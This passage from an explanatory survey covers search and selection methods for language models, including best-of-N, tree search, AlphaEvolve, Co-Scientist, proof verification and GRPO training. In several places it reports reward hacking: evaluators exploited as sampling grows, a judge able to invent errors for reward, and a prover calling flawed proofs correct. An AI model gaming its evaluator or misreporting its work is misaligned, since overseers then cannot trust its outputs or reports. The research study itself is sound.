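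The losses can be large in practice. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B and used a reward model to choose one. They compared this with a method that also lowers the scores of unusual answers. They trained a small network on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal activations. The network predicts poorly on answers unlike its training data, so they subtracted its prediction error from each answer's score.

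| Test | Reward model, best *N* | Reward model, *N* = 512 | With penalty, best *N* | With penalty, *N* = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the reward model ended up choosing a wrong answer almost every time. Ignoring the reward model and picking the least unusual answer worked better still, with 22.1% accuracy at 512 samples, so the reward model's scores were evidently making the selection worse.

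Some limits do not depend on unusual answers. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies wrong programs that pass incomplete unit tests. These false passes limit accuracy, as in Lu and colleagues' formula, and drawing more samples cannot raise that limit. Weaker models had more false passes. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

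Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested selection among possible movements for a simulated robot. The model controlling the robot suggests up to 75 short movements, and a physics simulator predicts the result of each and scores it for progress and safety. With an accurate simulator, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 49.8% and cut safety violations from 10.3% of runs to 4.5%. With errors added to the simulator, the same increase raised safe completions to only 47.0% and cut violations to only 9.1%. Selection still helped on average, but it made results worse on some tasks. In one task, placing a frying pan, the predicted score of the chosen movements rose from 0.12 to 0.20 while their true score fell from just above zero to just below it.

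They also tried choosing only from movements that the simulator predicted to be safe. With noise in the predicted positions of objects, the number of unsafe choices still grew from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. A larger pool contains more unsafe movements that the simulator wrongly predicts to be safe, and no filter that relies on the same predictions can catch them. Choosing at random among the high-scoring movements, with better-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, helped somewhat. With one type of simulator error, it raised safe completions from 48.7% to 53.0%.

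### Branching only where it helps

A search can also avoid many of these errors by making fewer choices. Most steps in a school mathematics problem have one sensible continuation, so generating five versions of "twice 30 is 60" wastes tokens and gives the evaluator a chance to pick a bad one. *Chain-in-Tree* (Li, 2026) adds a quick check before each step to decide whether to branch or just continue the chain.

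One version of the check prompts the model directly, and the other tests whether several sampled steps agree. Li added both to Tree of Thoughts, RAP and a third tree search. On GSM8K and a set of competition problems, the direct prompt reduced tokens, model calls and running time by 75–85%, often with little or no loss of accuracy. The agreement check saved up to 80% but was unstable in 1 to 4 of 14 settings, because the model wrote extremely long steps on a few problems.

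*Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue et al., 2025) introduces Adaptive Branching Monte Carlo Tree Search (AB-MCTS), which decides during the search how many branches to create. Each node is a complete answer, such as a program. At any node, the search can go wider by generating a new answer, or deeper by having the model revise an existing one using feedback such as failed tests. Standard Monte Carlo tree search fixes the number of branches in advance, but a language model can always produce another answer to the same prompt, and the best number of branches varies by problem.

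AB-MCTS makes this choice by *Thompson sampling*, because UCT needs a visit count and an average score, and an answer that does not exist yet has neither. For each option the program keeps a probability distribution over likely scores, draws one random number from each distribution, and takes the option with the highest draw. In one version this is a Beta distribution whose two parameters both start at 0.5. Each score *r* adds *r* to the first and 1 − *r* to the second, and the expected score is the first divided by their sum. If three new answers scored 0.8, 0 and 0.2, the parameters for going wider are 1.5 and 2.5, which gives an expected score of 0.375. If two revisions scored 0.9 and 0.7, the parameters for going deeper are 2.1 and 0.9, which gives 0.7. The search will usually go deeper, but both distributions are still broad, so it will sometimes try a new answer.

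Misaki and colleagues tested AB-MCTS on programming contest problems with up to 128 calls to GPT-4o or 512 calls to DeepSeek-V3. At the largest budgets, AB-MCTS solved more problems than best-of-N or a tree search with five branches per node, though with DeepSeek-V3 a clear advantage appeared only after 64 calls. It also usually beat best-of-N on three machine-learning competitions, but one version of AB-MCTS finished slightly behind on one of them.

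Extra computation kept improving results in these tests, but the evaluator was much better than most of those above. It scored each program by the share of the contest's public tests it passed, while separate hidden tests decided whether the final answer was right. Misaki and colleagues note that their method assumes a reliable evaluator, and that building one can be difficult. Wei and colleagues find that tree search is most effective where a program can check the final answer, as in mathematics and coding, with typical reported gains of 10–40% over a single answer.

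## Model judges and program checkers in large search systems

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve and Google's Co-Scientist use the same loop of proposing, scoring and selecting as Tree of Thoughts, but they run it for much longer and on problems whose answers nobody knows. They differ mainly in the evaluator. AlphaEvolve runs each candidate as code and measures the result, while Co-Scientist has a language model compare candidates. Systems that write mathematical proofs can use either kind of evaluator, because a model can read a proof and a program can check it once it is translated into a formal language.

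### Candidates that a program can score

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a system of the same name that searches for better computer programs. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs a program and returns one or more numbers. The scaffold then repeats five steps.

1. It draws a parent program and several other earlier programs from a database.
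2. It puts them into a prompt along with their scores.
3. A language model writes a change to the parent, as blocks of code to find and replace.
4. The scaffold applies the change and runs the evaluation function on the new program.
5. It adds the program and its scores to the database.

The database selects programs by a rule that favours high scores but also keeps programs of different kinds, so that one early success doesn't crowd out everything else. AlphaEvolve generated proposals with a mix of a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro. For many mathematical problems, it evolved a search procedure rather than the answer itself. The procedure had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far.

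AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of single numbers. The textbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for the 4 × 4 case. AlphaEvolve's method was the first improvement for complex matrices of this size in 56 years. The evaluator ran each candidate from several random starting points and recorded the fewest multiplications the candidate reached. It also rounded every number in a solution to the nearest integer or half-integer, so the method is exact. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time.

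Checking such a result requires no trust in the model, since anyone can multiply out the 48 products and compare. But the evaluation function still has to measure the right thing. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve worked for many months to find the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. If the user leaves out a constraint, a search this strong will tend to find solutions that violate it, and the program checker will accept them.

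Google has since made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers, as its engineer Tamulevičius announced. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it to code that computes on encrypted data, and only correct, high-ranking programs go back into the database. The open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. All of these systems need a score that a computer can calculate, which Novikov and colleagues say rules out tasks requiring manual experiments.

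### Hypotheses in a tournament

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for such tasks. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language, and the scaffold calls Gemini 2.0 with different prompts for different jobs. One prompt has the model read papers on the web and propose hypotheses. Another has it review each hypothesis for correctness and novelty. A third has it compare hypotheses in pairs in a tournament, using a simulated debate for those that rank highly. The model then writes new hypotheses by combining or simplifying the leading ones, and these enter the tournament too. Finally, it summarises the recurring criticisms, and the scaffold adds this summary to the prompts for the next round.

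The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. If A has rating *R*ₐ and B has rating *R*ᵦ, A's expected score is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400)).

After the match, A's rating changes by *K*(*S* − *E*), where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets how much one match counts. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Every new hypothesis in Co-Scientist starts with a rating of 1200. Suppose one is compared with a hypothesis rated 1300, and *K* is 32, a common choice in chess. The new hypothesis has an expected score of 0.36. If the judge prefers it, it gains 32 × 0.64, or about 20 points, and the ratings become about 1220 and 1280. If the judge prefers the higher-rated hypothesis, the new one loses only about 12 points, because a loss was the more likely result.

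Under this rule the average rating stays at 1200 however good or bad the hypotheses are. A rating therefore measures how often the judge prefers a hypothesis to its competitors. Gottweis and colleagues found that ratings rose throughout the computation on 203 research goals, with no sign of levelling off. On 15 goals set by biomedical experts, Co-Scientist's hypotheses were eventually rated above the experts' best guesses. But the same kind of model wrote and judged the hypotheses, and Gottweis and colleagues note that the ratings are not based on independent ground truth.

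Human experts were less decisive. On 11 of those goals, they ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three other models from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist's average rank was 2.36, the best of the four, but random ordering would give an average of 2.5. Four language models acting as judges also ranked it first.

Tests of individual parts show that the model can be a weak judge. When it reviewed already published ideas, it gave them an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without web access and 2.38 with it. On one test set, the chance that its review scored a correct solution above a wrong one was 0.52, about the same as a coin flip. Feedback from earlier reviews raised this to 0.60, still far below the 0.9 at which tree search became worthwhile in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

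The independent check was the laboratory.

| What the laboratory tested | Tried | Worked |
|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia drugs that oncologists picked from the top 30 | 5 | 3 |
| Leukaemia drugs with no earlier evidence | 3 | 1 |
| Drug combinations, first cell line | 7 | 5 |
| Drug combinations, second cell line | 7 | 3 |
| Targets for treating liver fibrosis | 3 | 2 |

These are good rates for drug discovery, but the tests had no comparable set of drugs chosen another way, and experts had already filtered the candidates, so it's hard to say how much the tournament contributed. KIRA6, the only success among the drugs without earlier evidence, inhibited one leukaemia cell line at one-eighteenth of the concentration that inhibited a non-cancerous control. Inhibiting two of the other three leukaemia lines took a higher concentration than inhibiting the control.

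In another test, Co-Scientist took two days to propose how certain mobile pieces of bacterial DNA spread between species. Its top-ranked hypothesis matched an unpublished finding by the research group that had chosen the question, so the group already knew that the question had an answer.

### Olympiad proofs and a trained judge

A proof in ordinary prose is easier to judge than a hypothesis about leukaemia because everything needed to check it is on the page, but no simple program can check it. The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad tested how far models could get without a program checker. Systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems.

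According to Google's description, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, its model explored and combined several possible solutions in parallel before answering. The competition's coordinators graded Google's proofs, while former medallists, according to The Decoder, graded OpenAI's. OpenAI said that its model reasoned for hours and used more computation when answering. But it withheld the technical details, according to The Decoder, so it is unknown whether a scaffold chose among attempts. OpenAI's model gave no answer to the sixth problem, and its developers told Scientific American that this was progress against made-up answers.

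DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, published its whole method in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). It trained the judge first. Mathematicians marked model-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound with minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed), and reinforcement learning rewarded the judge for giving the same marks. A judge could earn that reward by giving a bad proof a low mark while reporting an error that wasn't there. DeepSeek therefore trained a second judge to check whether the errors in a review are real, and multiplied the reward by its score. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the reviews, as scored by the second judge, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the marks.

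Then they trained the model to write proofs, using the judge's marks as the reward. A model that had to write and assess a proof in one response tended to declare the proof correct even when the judge easily found flaws. To reward accurate self-assessment too, they set the reward to 0.76 × the proof's mark + 0.24 × the accuracy of the model's own mark, reduced further if its written assessment was poor. With a good written assessment, the rewards are as follows.

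| Judge's mark | Model's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Admitting a flaw always pays better than hiding it, and fixing it pays better still.

For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues put the finished model in a scaffold, where it both wrote and judged.

1. The model writes 64 proofs and reviews each one 64 times, which makes 4,096 reviews.
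2. The program keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average marks.
3. It pairs each with eight of its reviews, preferring those that found faults, and the model writes a corrected proof from each pair.
4. The new proofs join the pool, and the program repeats the process up to 16 times, stopping if a proof passes all 64 reviews.

Human experts marked the highest-scoring proofs afterwards. The model fully solved five of the six Olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its proof.

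Passing 64 reviews is strong evidence only if the reviews fail independently. Suppose each review independently misses a subtle flaw 90% of the time. Then a flawed proof has about a 0.12% chance of passing all 64. But step 3 produces up to 512 new proofs per round, and if all of them had such a flaw, at least one would have a 45% chance of passing. A blind spot that all the reviews share would be worse, because more reviews would not help. This is the over-optimization problem again, and the experts' marking shows that it didn't spoil these results.

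### What OpenAI disclosed about its 2026 proofs

Research problems are harder to evaluate because there is no answer key and few people can check the proofs. In February 2026 an internal OpenAI model attempted the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge that mathematicians built from their own unpublished work. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. OpenAI first thought that six solutions were right but later withdrew its claim for one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. People had also prompted the model while it worked, against the challenge's rules, though The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reports that OpenAI later replaced this with a simple prompting strategy.

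By summer OpenAI was publishing proofs with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, describes ten such results on problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. Each cost under $2,000 at list prices, but OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve.

In October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, roughly one in eleven of the about 4,000 its model had attempted, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42%. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier of mathematics.

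OpenAI disclosed less about the search. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer setting. Leech and colleagues point out that this rules out the swarms of 10,000 agents used before. It also leaves little room for a large outside loop like AlphaEvolve's, so most of the trying and discarding probably happened within the agent's own run. In the announcement, OpenAI doesn't explain how the three hours were divided between writing and checking, or whether anything chose among several attempts. It published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. One of the most important, a major advance towards the Riemann hypothesis,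 came from a different procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more computation.

A Lean proof makes most of this irrelevant to whether the theorem is true. People only have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done this for the whole collection. The check is easy for the Riemann result, because the statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition.

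### Whether the checker has to be external

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a language model should generate candidate plans, and that a set of sound external critics should test each plan and return their objections until one passes. The model may also help write the critics' rules, provided that people check them. Any plan that passes is correct by the critics' standard, so the model's unreliability affects only whether the system finds one.

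Their evidence suggests that models retrieve plans instead of working them out. Claude 3 Opus solved 59% of 600 Blocksworld problems, but none when the names in the problems were disguised, a change that makes no difference to an ordinary planning program. They also note that a language model takes the same time to produce each token, however hard the question. Like Stechly and colleagues, they doubt that checking is easier for a model than solving, and they add that models cannot improve by training on plans they checked themselves.

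The argument about time is weak for current models, which can write thousands of tokens on a hard problem and a few on an easy one. The case against self-checking was stronger, and the GPT-4 experiments described earlier supported it. But Kambhampati and colleagues allowed an exception for models trained on corrections as well as correct answers. DeepSeekMath-V2 is such a model, since its judge was trained on experts' markings of flawed proofs. In the last two rounds of training, the judge's repeated reviews replaced human marking, and the model later earned gold-level scores. This is nearly a direct counterexample to the claim about self-improvement, though the process started with human markings and human experts confirmed the result.

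Another argument for model judges is that sound critics are often unavailable. No program can tell whether a drug will work or whether a prose proof is complete, and a system limited to what programs can check would never have suggested KIRA6. This argument is getting weaker in mathematics, since Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November 2026 that AI's ability to translate proofs into a form that programs can check is changing the field.

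The two sides are partly answering different questions. Kambhampati and colleagues want a guarantee, which favourable reviews can't provide, however many there are. Within a search, though, a judge only has to be right often enough to direct effort towards better candidates, and its mistakes mostly waste computation. Co-Scientist's judge put useful drugs near the top of its lists, but researchers needed laboratory tests to find out which four of the eight single drugs they tried were effective.

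## Search written out in the model's own text

In most of the systems above, a program keeps the list of states and picks the next one to work on. In a written search, the model does both itself. Researchers first taught models to do this by training them on texts that record whole searches, including failures.

### Turning a tree into a text

Countdown is the Game of 24 with a target that changes from puzzle to puzzle. To make 10 from 2, 3 and 5, a depth-first search worked through in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) tries two wrong first steps before it finds a right one. In shortened form:

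```
make 10 from 2, 3, 5
2 × 5 = 10, leaving 3, 10
3 + 10 = 13, no
10 − 3 = 7, no
back to 2, 3, 5
2 × 3 = 6, leaving 5, 6
5 + 6 = 11, no
6 − 5 = 1, no
back to 2, 3, 5
2 + 3 = 5, leaving 5, 5
5 + 5 = 10, yes
```

The text lists the states of the tree in the order the search visits them. The equations are proposals, the numbers left over are the world model's predictions, and "yes" and "no" are checks on finished results. A "back to" line serves as the selection rule because it determines which state the search extends next.

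In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a 250-million-parameter model from scratch on 500,000 texts of this kind, using puzzles with four input numbers. Twelve simple search programs generated the texts. Some searched breadth-first and others depth-first, guided by rough estimates of how close the remaining numbers were to the target. The programs solved only 57% of the puzzles, and Gandhi and colleagues kept the failed searches in the training data.

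The texts include every move from one state to another but not the estimates used to choose the moves. To predict where a search goes next, the model therefore has to learn to evaluate states internally. Its output shows which state it returns to, but not why it chose that state over the others.

The search-trained model solved 51.3% of new puzzles, while an identical model trained on 500,000 correct solutions without any search solved 25.7%. The search-trained model also predicted states well, making about two arithmetic errors per text. It did not settle on any one of the twelve programs' strategies. The states it chose overlapped most with those of one depth-first program (0.57, where 1 is identical).

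Gandhi and colleagues then trained the model further by rewarding correct answers, which added five or six percentage points. The improved models solved about 36% of a set of puzzles that the programs had missed while generating the data. They also solved about 4% of the puzzles that none of the twelve programs could solve. The second result is better evidence that a model can go beyond the searches it learned from.

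### A marker for abandoning a step

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Step Back to Leap Forward*, taught a model only when to abandon a step. Half of their training texts for Countdown were correct solutions. The other half were correct beginnings followed by one wrong step and a special marker for abandoning it. The wrong step could be a dead end, a miscalculation or the use of a number that wasn't available. The training loss excluded the wrong step, so the model learned to write the marker after a mistake without learning to make the mistake.

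The marker made almost no difference when the model worked alone. Llama 3.2 1B solved 28.9% of puzzles in one attempt after this training and 28.6% after training on solutions only. Accuracy rose to 70.7% when a scaffold sampled 32 outputs, discarded those with the marker, and returned the remaining output that the model had rated most probable. Going back one step from some of the marked outputs and trying again raised it to 73.5%. The marker was therefore mainly useful as an evaluator.

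This is an intermediate case, because the model judges but the code still selects. Yang and colleagues then trained the model on the correct solutions the scaffold had found. After one round of training, the model's single-attempt accuracy without the scaffold rose by about 40 points and nearly matched the scaffold's.

### Written search against many short attempts

In the Stream of Search comparison, the search-trained model could test many combinations in its one output, whereas the other model had to be right the first time. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, gave both kinds of model the same amount of computation. They trained small models from scratch on either the full text of depth-first searches or only the correct path from each search. The search-trained model wrote one text of up to 4,096 tokens. The solution-trained model wrote many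 short answers, and the puzzle counted as solved if an exact checker accepted any of them, which is best-of-N with a perfect evaluator.

| | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 17 million parameters | 38 million parameters |
| Puzzles solved by the program that wrote the searches | 57% | 98% |
| Steps in a solution | 3 | 50–60 cells to fill |
| Better at equal computation | many short answers | one written search |

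The same amount of computation produces fewer tokens in one long text than in many short ones, because a transformer's attention mechanism compares each token with itself and every earlier token in the same text. A text of *T* tokens therefore needs *T*(*T* + 1)/2 comparisons per layer, on top of a fixed amount of other work per token. One text of 4,096 tokens needs about 8.4 million comparisons, while 32 texts of 128 tokens need about 264,000 in total. By Qin and colleagues' formula, which includes the other work, the long text takes about 45% more computation than the 32 short ones for the 17-million-parameter model. With the computation used for one long search, the solution-trained model could write about 46 answers of 128 tokens.

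On Countdown, the search-trained model solved 102 of 200 test puzzles with its longest texts. The solution-trained model did better at every level of computation and usually needed fewer than ten attempts for the puzzles it solved.

Qin and colleagues trace the poor result on Countdown partly to imitation. The search-trained model made many of the same mistakes as the depth-first program and solved largely the same puzzles. Since that program solved 57% of them, a model that copied it perfectly would do no better. The search-trained model did not improve when enlarged from 3 million to 144 million parameters, while the solution-trained model kept improving with size. Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies helped, but the search-trained model still did not overtake the solution-trained one. In Sudoku the program solved nearly every board, so copying it was a good strategy, and larger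 models copied it better.

The search-trained model also wrote out steps it could have done silently. To test this, Qin and colleagues removed the last step of each attempt from the Countdown training texts, so that the model had to look one step ahead without writing it out. The new model solved 124 of the 200 puzzles, doing about as well as the solution-trained one. It still backtracked, but it used fewer tokens on attempts it could reject without writing them out.

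Puzzle depth also matters, because a short answer succeeds only if every step is right, which is much less likely over 50 steps than over three. A search that can go back does not have to start again after each mistake. When Qin and colleagues joined two Countdown puzzles end to end, the solution-trained model's lead shrank and in some cases reversed. Filling in ten more cells of each Sudoku board made the puzzles shallower and narrowed the written search's lead for the 38-million-parameter model, though the result for a 17-million-parameter model was unclear.

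They then continued training the Countdown models with reinforcement learning, on puzzles the models had already seen. The search-trained model improved at every level of computation and reached nearly 70%, well above the program it had learned from, and its mistakes stopped resembling that program's. The solution-trained model got much better at answering in one attempt, solving 82 of the 200 puzzles, but it had previously solved each of those 82 at least once in 64 tries. Its answers also became less varied, so drawing more of them no longer helped much. The two models probably improved differently because a model that writes only solutions can mostly be rewarded for answers it already gives occasionally, while a model that writes searches can also be rewarded for searching better.

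These are tiny models, each trained on one game, and a test of 200 puzzles leaves an uncertainty of several points. The set-up also favours short answers, because a perfect checker picks out the right one and this checking is not counted in the comparison. Taking a majority vote among the solution-trained model's answers instead did no better than a single answer. Reinforcement learning also started from a model already trained on hundreds of thousands of searches. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a much larger model, had no such demonstrations before its reinforcement learning.

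### Keeping track of a tree in plain text

A program that runs a tree search stores which state each new state came from. In a written search, the model has to work this out from the text. Stream of Search made this easier by numbering every state and writing the number whenever the search returned to one. Reasoning models don't number states in their chains of thought and just write something like "let me try another approach".

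A 2026 experiment measured how much the state numbers help. Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, was trained on written searches for three kinds of puzzle, and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded short, correct searches. In one version, each line gave only the action and the resulting state, while in the other it also gave the number of the earlier state that the action started from. For comparison, the same model was also used as the evaluator in an outside loop, where it saw one state at a time and code computed the result of each step. The hardest puzzle was Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares.

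| After reinforcement learning | Blocksworld | Finding a route on a grid | Sokoban | Steps tried in Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside loop | 99.8% | 100% | 99.1% | 64 |
| Written search, no numbers | 97.3% | 94.9% | 85.9% | 64 |
| Written search, numbered states | 100% | 100% | 89.6% | 53 |
| Numbered, with code blocking illegal moves | – | – | 98.9% | 55 |

The unnumbered written search did no better than an evaluator that saw only one state, even though the model could see the whole history. With numbers, it solved more puzzles and tried fewer steps. The numbers add nothing that can't be worked out from the earlier lines, so the model's difficulty was in using its history. For example, in 71% of the Sokoban puzzles that the unnumbered version failed, the search reached the goal but the model then wrote down the wrong sequence of moves. With numbers, that share fell to 45%.

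Reasoning models make similar bookkeeping mistakes when they search in ordinary prose. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the search trees behind Qwen3-8B's chains of thought for logic puzzles, the Game of 24 and planning problems. They found that some steps built on hypotheses the model had already rejected, while others dropped a hypothesis that could still have led to the answer. After dropping one, the model typically spent about a fifth of its text elsewhere before returning. This wasted tokens but hardly affected whether the final answer was right. The count of dropped hypotheses is uncertain, because human reviewers agreed with only 32% of the steps the method flagged as dropping one. Changing direction is also often sensible, since about half of the switches signalled by words like "alternatively" left a branch that could no longer succeed.

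### What changes without an outside loop

When a model writes out its own search, all of its earlier failures stay in its context, which is not true of most scaffolds. When GPT-4 proposed steps in Tree of Thoughts, for example, its prompt contained one state and nothing about the branches that had failed. A model writing its own search also doesn't need a separate call, with its own instructions and examples, for every proposal and judgement.

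Whether this memory helps depends on how well the model diagnoses its failures. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, study a model that makes repeated attempts, identifies a faulty step after each one and becomes less likely to take that step again. They prove that if the model can often find the *earliest* mistake, the number of attempts it needs grows only polynomially with the length of the solution, even when the chance of a correct independent attempt shrinks exponentially. This is because ruling out an early wrong step also rules out everything that follows from it. If the model finds only mistakes in the second half of the solution, its chance of choosing the right first step can stay the same for 2^(*n*/2) attempts, where *n* is the number of steps, or about a thousand attempts for a 20-step problem.

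Real models can also rely too heavily on earlier attempts. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5, Qwen3 and smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs answer competition mathematics and programming questions several times. Independent answers, combined by a vote or by tests, beat answers written in sequence, where the model could see its previous ones. The main problem was that later answers were too similar to earlier ones. Input length mattered less, since adding 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code left accuracy unchanged. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's fifth, seventh and eighth programs were identical, although it had been told each time which test had failed. These were separate rounds of answering, so the effect may be weaker within a single chain of thought.

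A written search also runs in sequence, and all of it must fit in the model's context window, the most text the model can take in at once. With five numbers instead of four, a Countdown search can run to 60,000 tokens. *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) lets the model hand parts of a search to copies of itself that run at the same time. Each copy returns only a successful path, so the failures don't take up space in the main text. With a window of 4,096 tokens, this method solved 83.4% of Countdown puzzles, compared with 60.0% for a single written search. With about the same running time, it solved 75.2%, compared with 57.3% for the single search. The model decides when to split the work, and ordinary code runs the copies. *Parason* (2026) applies a similar idea to reasoning models, but it puts all the parallel attempts, including the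 failures, back into the main text.

An outside loop also prevents bookkeeping errors that a model can make when it writes its own search, such as forgetting which states it has visited or continuing from one it has discarded. In the Sokoban experiment, a simple check for illegal moves closed nearly all of the gap with the outside loop. *TSLM* (Kim, Doo and Seo, 2026) gives code more of the bookkeeping. The model writes several possible next steps and marks each one as promising, dead or finished. Code then continues each promising branch in a separate context without the unrelated branches. On the Game of 24, Llama 3 8B solved 17% of puzzles after training on solutions only, 47% after training to write the whole search as one text, and 100% with this method.

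## How reinforcement learning brings out backtracking and self-checking

Unlike the small Countdown and Sudoku models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no special training on recorded searches before reinforcement learning. It got a reward for right answers in the right format, and its chains of thought came to include checks, restarts and changes of approach. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes the training in enough detail to follow one step. R1-Zero shows the effect of reinforcement learning more clearly than the later, better-known DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek also trained on chains of thought that people had filtered and corrected.

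### One training step

Guo and colleagues started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. They skipped the usual training on examples of good responses because they suspected that human-written reasoning would limit what the model tried.

1. A program picked 32 problems and put each into a fixed template. The template told the model to write its reasoning first and its answer second, each between markers.
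2. The model wrote 16 separate answers to each problem, 512 in all.
3. A program scored every answer. In mathematics it compared the final result with the known one, and in programming it ran the code on test cases.
4. The training algorithm compared each answer's score with the scores of the other answers to the same problem, and changed the weights accordingly.

The score had two parts with equal weight, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the right markers. Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models because they had seen models exploit the flaws of such evaluators during long training, the same over-optimization that worsens best-of-N with many samples. The score did not assess the reasoning itself. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought, which did not lower its score as long as the answer was right. The template asks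 for reasoning but doesn't mention checking or trying again.

### A group of eight answers

The algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It turns each answer's reward into an *advantage*, which measures how much better the answer did than its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem and two are correct. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. If all eight answers have the right format, the format reward raises every score equally and doesn't change the advantages.

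| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | no update | no update |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A rare success gets a large push, and a problem that the model always solves or always fails teaches it nothing.

Training then makes tokens more probable if they come from answers with positive advantages, and less probable if they come from answers with negative ones. Two measures keep the model from changing too fast. First, if ρ is a token's new probability divided by its old one, and *A* is the answer's advantage, the algorithm maximises the smaller of ρ*A* and the same product with ρ limited to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Once a token with a positive advantage has become 1 + ε times as probable, raising its probability further does not increase this quantity. Second,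 a penalty discourages drift from a recent copy of the model, which the program replaced every 400 steps.

An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network of about the same size to predict the eventual reward from each point in an unfinished answer. This evaluator of partial solutions is hard to train when the only reward comes at the end, and GRPO does not use one.

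*Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) explains that every token in an answer gets the same advantage. *DemoPSD* (2026) calls this a fundamental limitation, because the reward does not show which tokens contributed to success. So training does not reward backtracking directly. It makes a "wait" more probable if the answer was correct and less probable if it was wrong, along with every other token in that answer.

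The effect on backtracking depends on how often the answers that backtrack are correct. In the group of eight, suppose three answers backtrack, including the two correct ones. The pushes on those three add up to 1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58 = +2.88. If four answers backtrack and only one of them is correct, the sum is 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, which is zero, because the backtracking answers are then correct exactly as often as the group as a whole. Over thousands of groups, a habit grows if answers that show it do better than other answers to the same problem, but it can't grow if it never appears in a sample.

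### What changed over 10,400 steps

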